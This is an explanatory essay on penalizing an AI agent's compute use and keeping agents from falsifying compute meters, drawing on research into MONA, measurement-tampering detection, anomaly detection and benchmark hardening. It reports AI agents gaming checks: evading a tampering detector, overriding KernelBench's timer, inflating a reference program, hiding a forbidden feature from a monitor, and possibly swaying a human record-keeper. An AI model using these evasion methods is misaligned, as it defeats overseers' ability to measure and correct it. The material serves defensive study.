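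The tampering detector was a neural network trained on labelled examples. The researchers subtracted its estimated probability of tampering from the reward and ended the episode if that probability passed 0.5. The detector caught all tampering by a standard agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent trained against it eventually learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the cut-off in 46 per cent of episodes. METR warned that training language models against a monitor could have the same outcome.

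### Training on a forecast, one step at a time

Decoupled approval judges each step separately and also separates the action the overseer is asked about from the action the agent takes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", keeps only the step-by-step judging. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the reward it earns now plus the rewards that follow. MONA replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what the action led to.

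For a metered agent, this matters when tampering is a separate step. In the worked example at λ = 2, running the clock at half speed gains the agent 19.2 points. Suppose changing the clock uses 2 metered units, which loses the agent 4 points. The net reward for the change is then 15.2 points under ordinary training, but under MONA it is −4 points plus the overseer's forecast. If the overseer sees no use in slowing the clock, MONA training discourages the change, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as tampering.

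Farquhar and colleagues prove this with a causal influence diagram. Under MONA, no path runs from an action through later states to the agent's training reward, so influencing those states can't be an instrumental goal. The agent can still gain by influencing the current state or the overseer's opinion. MONA therefore doesn't help if a single command slows the clock and runs the job, because the immediate reward already includes the saving. The designer has to make each step small enough to evaluate, which may be difficult when one step can be an entire program.

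One of their tests uses a sensor the agent can block. The agent moves around a grid, usually four by four, with two boxes and a hole in one corner. It earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step, for at most 50 steps. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designer wants only one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn almost twice as much.

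The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, but with longer horizons it did. When they added noise to the forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without blocking. If blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, the agent could have a longer horizon without learning to block it. Designers wouldn't normally know how many steps the easiest form of tampering takes, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously.

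Neural networks gave similar results over ten training runs per method. MONA also broke the habit in an agent that started out always blocking the camera, so it can remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from discovering it. However, the forecasts came from a policy that already did the task perfectly in the intended way. The experiment shows that one-step training can remove the incentive to block a sensor, but it doesn't show that a real overseer could supply forecasts this good.

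MONA can also lower performance. In the grid, the agent gives up the second box, which the designer didn't want anyway. A test with language models measured how much reward is lost. A model summarised a loan application, then decided from the summary alone whether to accept it. It earned 1 point for matching the recorded decision and lost 1 point otherwise. The researchers had made the applicant's nationality predict every decision, while income and expenses predicted only 70 per cent. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The best possible average was 1 point with nationality and 0.4 without it. With ordinary training, the model averaged above 0.4 by conveying nationality through the tone of the summary, while with MONA it averaged roughly 0.4.

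In that test, the designer didn't want the model to earn the reward it lost. But MONA would also keep an agent from learning a good plan that its overseer couldn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a winning move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first baffled expert players. In 2025, they judged that current systems probably didn't need MONA and recommended more monitoring first.

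### Estimating the cost before the action runs

A compute penalty is awkward for both methods because a meter reports what an action used only after the action has run. Decoupled approval asks about actions the agent may never take, for which there may be no reading at all. MONA could include a reading in the immediate reward, but an action that falsifies its own reading would then benefit at once. To avoid this, the designer needs an estimate ĉ of the computation an action would use, and a score of

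estimated value of the action − λ × ĉ

The obvious way to get ĉ is to run the action on a copy of the machine and read the copy's meter, but this could bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues had a separate, fixed model finish the task and used its result as the forecast. The agent again learned to slip nationality into the summary for the fixed model to use. Similarly, an action that slows the clock before computing would also slow the copy's clock, so ĉ would be too low.

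A designer could instead fit the estimate to readings taken before the agent begins to act. Kumar and colleagues point out that the agent has little or no opportunity to tamper with these. But they expect realistic systems to alternate between collecting data and training, and each new round gives the agent another chance to falsify the readings.

Compute use is sometimes easy to estimate. If every token that a language model writes counts as an action, ĉ is nearly constant. The other half of the score is then harder, because someone has to judge whether one more token of reasoning is worth having. If an action is a whole program, its value may be easier to judge, but no general method can predict how long an arbitrary program will run. The designer could instead base the penalty on a compute ceiling that the agent requests. At λ = 2, an agent that requests 20 units would lose 40 points however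 much it used. Slowing the clock wouldn't reduce that penalty, but it might let the program run past the ceiling.

Decoupled approval also adds to the computation it is supposed to limit. The agent has to sample the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, so if it reasons at length before each action, it has to reason twice. The estimate for an action may also leave out the reasoning that led to it, even though that reasoning is the main target of the penalty.

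Any estimator will underestimate the compute that some actions use. A short command can start a very long search, and training will favour such commands if their estimates are too low. The designer could correct the estimator with later meter readings, but an action that slows the clock before computing would produce a low reading. The estimator would then learn to give that action a low estimate, and the agent would receive a high score whenever it asked about the action. The proof for decoupled approval excludes such self-aggrandizing actions. To keep the correction from training the agent to tamper, the designer would need readings from a meter that the agent couldn't alter.

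## Detecting a false reading

Even if the agent can alter every meter it has, a designer might be able to recognise the false readings and discard them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a machine-learning problem. Several measurements all indicate that some outcome occurred, such as a diamond still being in its vault. The detector has to distinguish real positives, where the outcome did occur, from fake positives, where it didn't and something falsified the measurements.

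With a compute penalty, several meters might measure the same run to check whether it stayed within its budget. A fake positive would then be a run that went over budget while every meter showed it under.

The designer has three things to work with:

- Trusted examples, which are simple enough for people to rule out tampering, so the measurements are known to be right.
- Untrusted examples, for which the designer has the measurements but doesn't know whether they are right.
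- A predictor, which is a language model trained to forecast each measurement from a description of what happened.

The predictor is useful because it has to forecast false readings as well as true ones. If an agent's program slows the clock to half speed and then computes for 40 seconds, an accurate predictor will forecast a reading of 20 seconds. To do so, it probably has to represent both the computation and the change to the clock somewhere in its network, where a detector could look for them.

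### Four artificial datasets

Roger and colleagues built four datasets for testing detectors. They created examples in which the measurements and the outcome sometimes disagree, rather than training an AI to tamper.

| Dataset | Outcome | Measurements | How the measurements can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object is still in a list after a short program runs | The list's highest shine, its highest hardness and its printed contents | The program removes the diamond, adds a hard rock, and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents |
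| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets its profit target | An auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and follows up transactions | The AI fakes the website, the calls and the records |
| Text properties | A text meets the last condition on a list | Three properties that an edited version should have if the text meets the condition | Other conditions on the list trigger similar edits |
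| Function correctness | A function does what its description asks | Test cases, usually 5 to 10 | The function gives right answers only for the tested inputs |

In the stories, GPT-4 supplied both the auditor's findings and the true outcome.

The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. One baseline learned only from trusted examples. Another learned to predict all the measurements, in the hope that it would be less confident about fake positives. To set an upper bound, the researchers trained the same network on the correct answers, which a designer wouldn't normally have.

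The most successful method, probing for evidence of tampering, relies on attempts that only partly worked:

1. Train the predictor on all the examples.
2. Freeze it and record its activations, the numbers inside the network, for each example.
3. Collect the untrusted examples whose measurements disagree with each other.
4. Train a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to tell these from trusted examples.
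5. Apply the probe to the untrusted examples whose measurements are all positive, and flag those that resemble the examples with disagreements.

Two other methods train a probe on the frozen predictor. The dirtiness probe learns to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives, on the assumption that fake positives look less like the trusted ones than real positives do. Probing after concept erasure first removes the average difference in activations between untrusted examples with all measurements positive and the other untrusted examples. It then trains a probe on trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements are positive. The probe can't use the removed difference, so it may have to rely on the outcome itself.

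The fourth method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrains the whole predictor. The predictor still learns to predict each measurement separately. But when it learns to predict whether all the measurements are positive, training leaves out the untrusted examples in which they are all positive. The predictor may then base this overall prediction on the actual outcome, without learning that tampering can also make every measurement positive.

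On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all above the baselines. Roger and colleagues describe four methods as close to the ceiling in one place and well short of it in another. On the stories, probing for evidence did best but scored far below the nearly perfect ceiling, and exclusion fine-tuning did poorly. Probing for evidence also beat the baselines on text properties, but no method did significantly better than the baselines on function correctness.

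The method probably works only if partial tampering leaves clear traces. If the bank's website shows a profit and the bank denies it over the phone, someone has probably interfered. But if a function passes four tests and fails two, it is probably just wrong. Roger and colleagues think this makes the last two datasets less realistic, so the failures there may be weaker evidence about real tampering.

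Probing for evidence also failed in a variant of the stories that stated whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe may have learned to predict whether the auditor would notice, which gives the wrong answer when tampering succeeds completely. In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the paper, the researchers expect the method to be useful but call it "not a robust technique".

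### Detecting an unusual cause

Later researchers have mostly worked on the broader problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, which means finding outputs that a model produces for an unusual reason. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* uses the diamond to explain it. A predictor normally forecasts that the diamond will appear on camera because the diamond is there and reflects light. If the predictor makes the same forecast for another reason, the designer should investigate, even if nobody knows what that reason is.

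In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained two models to answer correctly when a question came with one set of names and to use a faulty rule when it came with another. They then tested detectors that learned what was normal from easy questions with the first set of names and had to spot the faulty rule on harder questions with unfamiliar names. The best average AUROC was 0.85 for a Mistral model and 0.76 for a Llama model. When the detectors could also learn from unlabelled test questions, the best averages rose to 0.94 and 0.79. Detection was often easy on arithmetic, but it was close to chance on most other tasks with Llama.

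These results are weaker than earlier ones. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reported an average of 0.95 on a version with only two names, Alice and Bob. Johnston and colleagues suspected that those detectors were partly responding to the names, and adding more names made most tasks harder. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* called the Llama results "discouraging".

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more successful method that doesn't read activations. It makes many small changes to a model's weights and records how the model's error changes on trusted inputs and on the input under test. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably handles the inputs in the same way. Otherwise, the method flags the input under test. In language models with planted backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger sets off), it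 consistently scored above 0.98.

A planted backdoor may be easier to find than tampering that an agent learns alongside its ordinary skills. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy backdoor uses parts of the network that can change without affecting normal behaviour. But an agent that slows a clock may use the same skills it needs for honest system administration. Detection is also difficult because current tools for decomposing a network identify active features but not the mechanisms that produce them (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). This newer work suggests that detection may be possible in some settings, but it doesn't provide a tested detector for falsified compute readings.

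### Cross-checking compute meters

A designer can catch some false readings without looking inside any network. Suppose a job takes 40 seconds, 12 kilojoules of energy, 400 trillion arithmetic operations and 8 terabytes of memory traffic, and a separate meter measures each. The chip draws 300 watts on average and can't draw more than 400.

| What happens | Seconds | Kilojoules | Trillion operations | Terabytes moved |
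|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does the whole job | 40 | 12 | 400 | 8 |
| It stops halfway | 20 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| It does the whole job with the clock at half speed | 20 | 12 | 400 | 8 |
| It does the whole job and halves every reading | 20 | 6 | 200 | 4 |
| It sends half the job to another machine | 20 | 6 | 200 | 4 |

When only the clock runs at half speed, the readings imply an average of 600 watts, which is impossible for this chip. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) formalizes this reasoning. A measurement anomaly changes only one reading, while a change in the underlying process can also affect whatever depends on it. If the agent really computes less, the energy and memory readings should fall too.

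That model assumes anomalies occur independently. Suppose an agent tries to falsify four meters separately, with a 50 per cent chance of success on each. It falsifies all four about 6 per cent of the time and leaves a mixture of true and false readings about 88 per cent of the time. With a 95 per cent chance on each, it falsifies all four 81 per cent of the time. If all four readings pass through one program, a single edit can halve them all and leave them in agreement. Roger and colleagues are similarly more hopeful about detecting tampering made up of separate parts than tampering that affects every measurement at once.

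Meters that measure different quantities can still fail together. For example, if an operation counter and a memory counter report through the same driver, an agent that changes the driver could make both readings wrong. A designer would therefore want the meters to use separate sensors, software and access permissions.

Independence doesn't help against off-meter computation. In the last row of the table, all four readings are correct, so there is nothing false to detect. A meter for network traffic might show the request, but not how much computing it started. A reader of the researchers' post raised the same difficulty for a power plant, arguing that people can monitor only a small part of the world and an AI might act outside it.

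Legitimate changes can also alter the usual relation between meters. For example, after a switch to lower numerical precision, a detector that learned the old relation may flag a run without tampering. The trusted period should include different numerical precisions, power modes and kinds of work, all with known compute use. Even then, the detector may wrongly flag an efficient method that the agent finds later.

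A looser tolerance reduces such false alarms but lets the agent tamper gradually. If the agent slows the clock by 1 per cent per task, and the detector compares each run only with the one before, the clock will be running at half speed after 69 tasks. Sandia National Laboratories' *AI Cyber Threat Hunting* (2026) describes this risk for physical systems, where individually acceptable changes can add up to a significant one. Comparing every run with the original trusted period would catch the drift sooner, but would also flag more legitimate changes.

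For harder cases, the designer could train a predictor to forecast all four readings from the agent's code, then apply the probing methods to the predictor. This assumes that the predictor must infer the agent's true compute use to forecast the readings. If it can forecast them all from superficial features of the code, the probe may find no representation of true use.

A reviewer of *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* objected that people can't construct robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do. This objection is weaker for compute than for something like good research, because computing has several physical effects that instruments can measure. Finding all the machines involved is probably harder than measuring them.

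### How many alarms are right

Even an accurate detector can give mostly false alarms if tampering is rare. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and tampers with the meter in 1 per cent of them. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the tampered runs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, it raises 585 alarms, of which 495 are false.

| | Tampered runs | Honest runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
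| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 15 per cent of the alarms are correct. To raise that to half while still catching the same 90 tampered runs, the detector would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of the honest runs. IETF's *Anomaly Detection Evaluation* (2026), a draft on monitoring networks, cites a real deployment that had a similar problem, with 20 service disruptions and 52 false positives.

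The published AUROCs don't show this because AUROC doesn't depend on how common tampering is. They can be converted into rough numbers of alarms by assuming that a detector's scores for honest and tampered runs form two bell curves of equal width. In the table, the false-alarm rate is 5 per cent for every detector, so each one wrongly flags 495 honest runs.

| AUROC | Test in which a detector scored about this | Tampered runs caught, out of 100 | Share of alarms that are right |
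|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | Planted backdoors | 90 | 15% |
| 0.93 | Diamond in a vault | 67 | 12% |
| 0.85 | Quirky Mistral model | 43 | 8% |
| 0.76 | Quirky Llama model | 26 | 5% |

The detector in the first illustration is therefore better than the best one on the diamond dataset.

The detector could still be useful for discarding suspicious runs. If the designer throws out all 585 flagged runs, the share of tampered runs among the rest falls from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The designer also loses 5 per cent of the honest runs, which may matter little in training but matters more if those runs include the agent's best new ways of saving computation. Roger and colleagues suggest that discarding a fixed share of the most suspicious examples might be enough in practice.

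The designer also has to choose a threshold without knowing which runs involved tampering. For the diamond dataset, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the unlabelled scores and aimed to miss 5 per cent of the fake positives. They missed 3.8 per cent with one probe and 3.5 per cent with another. But fake positives made up a tenth of the untrusted training examples. If only 1 run in 100 involves tampering, the curve for tampered runs will be much harder to find.

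A second detector could reduce false alarms if its mistakes were independent of the first's. Two such detectors, each like the one in the illustration, would both flag 81 tampered runs and about 25 honest ones, so about three quarters of the joint alarms would be right. However, Johnston and colleagues found that detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between some pairs. Detectors that estimated the effect of changing parts of the network were less correlated with these, but simply combining the two types didn't improve performance. Pairing a probe with a cross-check between physical meters might work better.

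### Training against the detector

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, so nothing in their tests was trying to evade the detector. They left tests of evasion for future work, although one intended use of their detectors is to train AI systems not to tamper. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a similar use for a hoped-for technology, which would flag reward hacking and let developers train against the flags.

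Fining every flagged run can deter tampering while the detector remains accurate. In the earlier worked example at λ = 2, slowing the clock to half speed gains the agent 19.2 points. If the detector flags 90 per cent of tampered runs and 5 per cent of honest ones, tampering raises the chance of a fine by 85 percentage points, so any fine above 22.6 points outweighs the gain.

During training, the agent may learn a form of tampering that the detector flags only 10 per cent of the time. The fine would then have to exceed 384 points, and false alarms would take an average of more than 19 points from each honest run. If the detector flags the new form no more often than honest work, no fine is large enough. An agent in REALab found such a gap in detection when it learned to move the blocks a little at a time.

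Training the agent can also remove the examples that probing for evidence learns from, which are runs where the readings disagree. An agent that loses reward for inconsistent readings will produce fewer such runs, leaving mostly honest runs and fully successful tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training another model to tamper in a safer environment. Those examples would help only if they resemble what the agent does.

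A detector that doesn't read activations may be harder to evade. Keenan and colleagues report strong results even on models altered to hide backdoors from activation-based detectors. An agent trained directly against their method could still find a weakness in it.

A designer can instead keep the detector out of training and use it only for audits. Training then never rewards the agent for evading the detector, so an alarm is more likely to remain informative. But training still rewards any tampering that works. By the time an audit finds the tampering, the agent may have learned the habit, and the designer has to repair the meter and retrain the agent.

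A designer who keeps retraining after failed audits may also end up with a tampering agent that passes. Suppose the meter is so exposed that every training run produces an agent that tampers, and the audit misses 10 per cent of these agents. If the designer retrains up to ten times, changing only the random starting point, there is a 65 per cent chance that one of the agents will pass. Selecting agents by audit result is a weaker push towards evading the detector than training on every alarm, but enough repetition has a similar effect.

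Using separate detectors for training and audits would help only if the agent can't evade both in the same way, so two probes on the same activations would probably be a poor choice. An agent that knows about an audit may behave honestly during it and tamper later, so the auditor should sample ordinary runs without warning and compare the meter readings with records the agent can't edit.

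## Keeping the meter out of the agent's reach

Records that the agent can't edit have to come from a meter that it can't alter. No meter is safe from every agent for all time. A timer run by the operating system may be safe from a program with an ordinary user account, but not from the same program once it has administrator rights. A claim about protection therefore has to name an agent, the actions it can take and a period. Given those, a meter is

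- tamper-proof if no sequence of those actions within the period moves the meter state θ outside its intended range;
- tamper-resistant to level s if every sequence that does so takes at least s units of some resource, such as time or computation;
- tamper-evident if every such sequence leaves a trace that a named inspector would find by a named date.

The date matters because an agent in training can learn from a false reading before the inspector finds the trace, unless the designer withholds the reward until the inspection. None of the three terms covers off-meter computation or a badly chosen unit, neither of which changes θ.

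A designer can put the meter in the agent's own program or move it outward.

| Place | What the meter counts | What the designer has to trust | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | Time or operations between two points in the code | All the other code in that program | Work before, after or outside those points |
| The operating system | Processor time used by each program | The core of the system and everyone with administrator rights | Other machines, and often the GPU |
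| Protected hardware | Time or instructions inside a sealed part of the chip | The chip's maker, its secret keys and the sealed code | Everything outside the sealed part |
| A separate machine | Time from request to reply, or the messages sent | The second machine and the link to it | How many processors worked, and work done after the reply |
| The building's supply | All electricity and network traffic | The wiring plan and the people who read the meters | Computation elsewhere, and power from batteries |

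Meters further from the agent's program are generally harder for the agent to reach, but their readings are less specific. A counter inside the program can measure each search separately, while a building's electricity meter only measures the agent's power use together with everything else in the building, such as the air conditioning.

### Inside the agent's own program

KernelBench, the set of GPU programming tasks on which Li and colleagues trained their model, had an inner meter that was exposed to tampering. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* that KernelBench timed programs with a standard Python function. Any code in a Python program can replace such a function, so a submission could substitute one that always returned zero and be credited with an infinite speedup.

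If a meter compares two runs, an agent can distort the result by tampering with either one. KernelBench, for example, compares a submission with a reference program. In one attack, a model found the reference program in memory and made it do pointless multiplications before each timed run, which produced a reported speedup of 93,862 times. Charging an agent for its compute use relative to a baseline has the same weakness, because the agent can inflate the baseline.

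Zhong and colleagues tried to close such openings automatically, with three language models in a loop:

1. A "hacker" gets up to three attempts to pass the check without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" rewrites the check to block whatever worked.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly, and the rewrite stays only if the solver passes.

The loop repeats until the hacker fails or ten rounds have passed. The hacker can read the check's source code. Fixers working on different tasks share their repairs, which helps because the same exploit often works on many tasks. On KernelBench, every task used the same timer, and the final check for one task consisted entirely of repairs made for 13 other tasks.

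The researchers then tested the repaired checks with models stronger than those in the loop. These attackers couldn't read the checks, though some received a description of a published exploit. Terminal Bench, the second set of tasks, involves work at the command line.

| Test | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a published exploit | 62% | 0% |
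| KernelBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without a hint | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, Claude Opus 4.7 without a hint | 61% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest work by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro with a published exploit | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, Gemini 3.1 Pro without a hint | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest work by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 65% |

The zeros are limited evidence that the repaired check is secure. An attack on KernelBench counted as a success only if the reported speedup was at least 12 times, so slowing a clock to half speed, which would only double the apparent speed, would not have counted. The researchers also collected the attacks once and replayed them against each version of the check, so the attackers had no chance to adapt. Each model made only 49 attempts without a hint, and with no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 6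 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The hacker in the loop was still finding new exploits when the run stopped after 14 rounds. The attackers also couldn't read the repaired check, so the results don't show that it is tamper-proof against an attacker who could.

The fixes also blocked honest work. For KernelBench, the researchers had replaced the solver with a fixed reference solution to save computation. That solution never used the standard function for loading custom GPU code, so nobody noticed when the fixers blocked it. The final check the loop produced rejected every honest submission. The 98 per cent in the table comes from a version in which the researchers had relaxed two defences, one of which ran each trial in isolation. Relaxing them in the final check let no attacks back in. But relaxing the fifth-round check in the same way raised the success rate of Gemini's unhinted attacks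 from 0 to 61 per cent, which shows that a check can appear secure simply because it rejects almost everything.

Some things can't be checked from inside a container, an isolated software environment without access to the underlying disk. One Terminal Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but the check runs in a container, where the result looks the same as ordinary deletion. Zhong and colleagues conclude that such tasks need a different set-up, not a better check. A compute meter in a container likewise misses work that leaves no trace there.

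Other researchers discard suspicious results. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let agents refine each KernelBench program for 50 rounds and invalidated any version that contained prohibited code patterns or reused the reference's output. The equivalent for a compute penalty is to give no reward for a run whose meter fails a check.

### The operating system and separate processes

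An operating system normally stops one program from rewriting another's memory, so moving the meter out of the agent's program blocks the simplest attacks. The operating system also keeps its own record of the processor time each program uses. For years, some systems did this by sampling. A clock ticked at regular intervals, and the system attributed the whole interval to whichever program was running at the tick.

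Sampling gives fair totals on average if a program's activity is unrelated to the ticks. Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson (2007), in *Secretly Monopolizing the CPU Without Superuser Privileges*, showed that a program without administrator rights could time its activity around the ticks and take any share of the processor. On some systems, the list of running programs then showed it using no processor time, and the missing time appeared under another program's name or nowhere. Checkmarx's *CVE-2007-3720*, an entry in a catalogue of security flaws, records the problem in version 2.4 of the Linux kernel and rates its severity as low, at 2.1 out of 10. That rating is reasonable for a nuisance on a shared computer, but the same flaw would remove an agent's compute penalty.

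The program never touched the clock or the accounts, so this was off-meter computation rather than tampering, and a tamper-proof clock would not have prevented it. The general fix is to measure how long each program runs instead of sampling. Tsafrir and colleagues wrote a Linux patch that did this and removed the problem with negligible overhead.

Recent benchmarks put the timer in a separate process, which has its own memory. *CANN Bench*, which tests programs for Huawei's Ascend chips, starts a new process for each operation it tests and rejects a run if the timing functions can no longer be trusted. It restricts programs that use several GPU-style work queues, because the evaluator can't yet monitor all the queues reliably. Human reviewers check precompiled code.

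*CANN Bench* also calculates the shortest time in which the chip can do each job. Six parts of the chip can work at once, so a job takes at least as long as the busiest part needs to do its share. The calculation divides the work among the parts to make this time as short as possible. A measured time below this minimum triggers a review, since either the minimum or the measurement must be wrong.

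This catches only extreme falsification. The benchmark's speed score is

score = (T_base − T_min) / ((T − T_min) + (T_base − T_min))

where T is the measured time, T_base is the time of the existing program and T_min is the chip's limit. Suppose the limit is 10 milliseconds and the existing program takes 30. A submission that takes 25 should score 0.57. If it could make the timer read 11, it would score 0.95 without crossing the limit. The other defences would have to catch that, and *CANN Bench* gives no exploit rates with and without them.

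*RealisticTritonBench* times a complete service instead of a single GPU program. It installs each generated program in the software that runs a language model. A client in a separate process sends a request and times how long the first token and each later token take to arrive. Hiding work in an extra queue doesn't shorten the measured time, because the reply can't be correct until that work is finished. Reusing old results doesn't help the agent much, because later calculations use the program's output thousands of times and a stale result soon makes the model less accurate.

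This is a good argument, but it rests on the design. *RealisticTritonBench* reports no attacks on its timer. Its measured speedups at least look plausible, since the service took about 4 per cent longer per token on average with the generated programs. Timing the whole service also makes small savings hard to measure. Repeated runs varied by about 1 per cent, and a program counts as worse only if it slows the service by more than 2 per cent. A penalty based on such a timer would barely change for a search that took a thousandth of the total time.

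The timed program is also much more limited than an agent. It runs where the evaluator puts it and has no command line. An agent with a command line and administrator rights could stop the client's process or change the machine's clock, so keeping the processes separate would not protect the reading.

### Protected hardware and virtual machines

Cloud companies that bill by the second face a similar problem, because they and their customers may not trust each other's counts. One solution is an enclave, a sealed part of a processor whose memory even the operating system can't read or change. Code in the enclave measures use and signs the total with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the record came from the enclave and that nobody has altered it since.

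In *S-FaaS*, Alder, Asokan and colleagues (2019) built such a meter for short programs that customers run on a provider's machines. It measures computing time and memory inside the enclave, and added less than 6.3 per cent to response times on standard benchmarks. In *AccTEE*, Goltzsche, Nieke and colleagues (2019) instead inserted counting instructions into programs before running them in an enclave, which slowed the programs by at most 10 per cent. Either slowdown seems acceptable when the penalty is meant to stop an agent from searching for hours.

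A signature protects a record from alteration but can't show whether other records are missing. If the agent's machine passes the records on, the agent could leave out those that show heavy compute use. If the records are numbered, an inspector who receives 1, 2 and 4 knows that 3 is missing. But withholding the last record leaves no gap in the numbers, so the designer also needs a deadline after which a missing record counts as maximum usage.

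The designer also has to trust the chip. In 2018, researchers published an attack called Foreshadow that extracted the keys Intel's processors use to prove that an enclave is genuine. Anyone with such a key could sign records for an enclave that didn't exist. Even an intact enclave measures only what runs inside it. If the agent does its planning in an ordinary program and uses the enclave only for the last step, the signed total is correct for that step but omits the compute used for planning.

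Blockchains show the same limit more clearly. Ethereum, a network of computers that jointly keep one ledger, charges programs on the ledger in a unit called gas. Every basic operation in the ledger's virtual machine has a price, such as 3 units for an addition and 5 for a multiplication, and a program stops when it has used up the gas its sender allowed. Many computers repeat every operation and reject a result with the wrong total, so altering the counter on one machine doesn't change the total the network accepts.

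But gas doesn't measure work done outside that machine. An agent that has to find the two prime factors of a large number can search for a week on its own computers and then submit the factors, and it pays gas only for multiplying them together to check the answer. Fixed prices can also be wrong, which lets attackers exploit a meter that counts correctly. In 2016, attackers slowed the network with an operation that made computers read from disk but cost only 20 units of gas, and Ethereum's developers raised its price to 700.

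### Another machine, and the building around it

If the meter runs on a separate machine, the agent can't control it directly, even with administrator rights on its own machine. The separate machine can record when it sends a task and when the answer comes back. It shouldn't rely on usage reports from the agent's machine, because the agent could alter them. It also needs a way to stop the agent from working after the agent has replied, such as switching off the agent's machine.

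Some researchers want to attach meters to chips, mainly to check whether companies and countries follow rules on large AI projects. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent approaches in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. They caution that many of the technologies have not yet been built or stress-tested. The monitoring devices would suit a compute penalty because they could observe a chip without running on it, but they are intended for organisations with thousands of chips. Detecting an extra minute of search by one agent would require much finer measurements.

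A meter on the building's electricity supply gives only a very coarse count of operations, but it gives a firm upper limit. Suppose the supply can deliver 10 kilowatts, or 36 megajoules in an hour, and the building's chips need at least 30 joules per trillion operations. Then no agent can perform more than 1.2 million trillion operations in the building in that hour, whatever it does to the software. A single job of 400 trillion operations would use 12 kilojoules, or 0.03 per cent of the hour's supply, which ordinary changes in lighting and cooling would hide. The limit assumes that nobody has brought in a battery or a more efficient chip.

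Capping network traffic doesn't cap the agent's computing, because a short request can start a large computation elsewhere. The designer has to cut the connection or allow only destinations that either do no computing for the agent or report how much they do. Even then, data that enters the building may contain the results of earlier searches.

Somebody also has to read the outer meters and enter the numbers. Kumar and colleagues warn that the usual assumption that feedback is secure may be unrealistic for embedded agents, and they count human supervisors among the processes an agent might corrupt. Software may be unable to alter an electrician's meter, but an agent that emails the person who copies its readings into a spreadsheet could influence what that person enters.

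### Showing a minimum and showing a maximum

Proving that somebody did a lot of computing is much easier than proving that they did only a little. Bitcoin relies on the easier kind of proof. Its computers try inputs to a hash function, a calculation whose output looks random, until an output falls below a target. If one input in 2^20 works, finding one takes about a million attempts on average, while checking it takes one.

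A single solution could be luck, since the chance of finding one in a tenth of the expected number of attempts is about 10 per cent. But if the designer asks for 100 solutions, the chance of finding them all with less than half the expected work is below one in a hundred million. The proof therefore gives a reliable lower bound on the work, as long as the hash function has no shortcut, but it doesn't show who did the work.

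An agent penalized for using compute has an incentive to underreport its use, so the designer needs an upper bound on the agent's total compute. Verifying a single calculation can't provide that bound, because even a perfect proof that a program ran for exactly 1,000 steps doesn't rule out another program running at the same time. The designer has to account for all the hardware the agent could have used.

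If the designer can do that, a lower bound on one kind of work becomes an upper bound on the rest. Suppose the hardware within the agent's reach can do at most P units of computation per second, and the period lasts T seconds. If the agent proves that this hardware did W units of puzzle-solving in that time, then its other computation satisfies

c ≤ P × T − W

Hardware that can do 100 units of work a second can do 6,000 units in a 60-second period. If the agent proves that it did 5,900 units of puzzle work in that period, it had at most 100 units left for searching.

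The bound depends on P being accurate. If the agent also has a hidden machine of the same speed, it can do up to 6,000 more units and submit the same proofs. It could instead solve the puzzles on the hidden machine and search on the known one. The method also uses nearly all the computing it is supposed to limit, so it would suit a designer who wants a mild agent but not one who wants to save energy.

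Most of the work therefore falls to whoever estimates P, who has to list the chips, check the cables and block outside accounts. This is easier when the agent is confined to one computer in a sealed room than when it can open and pay for a cloud account.

### How long isolation has to last

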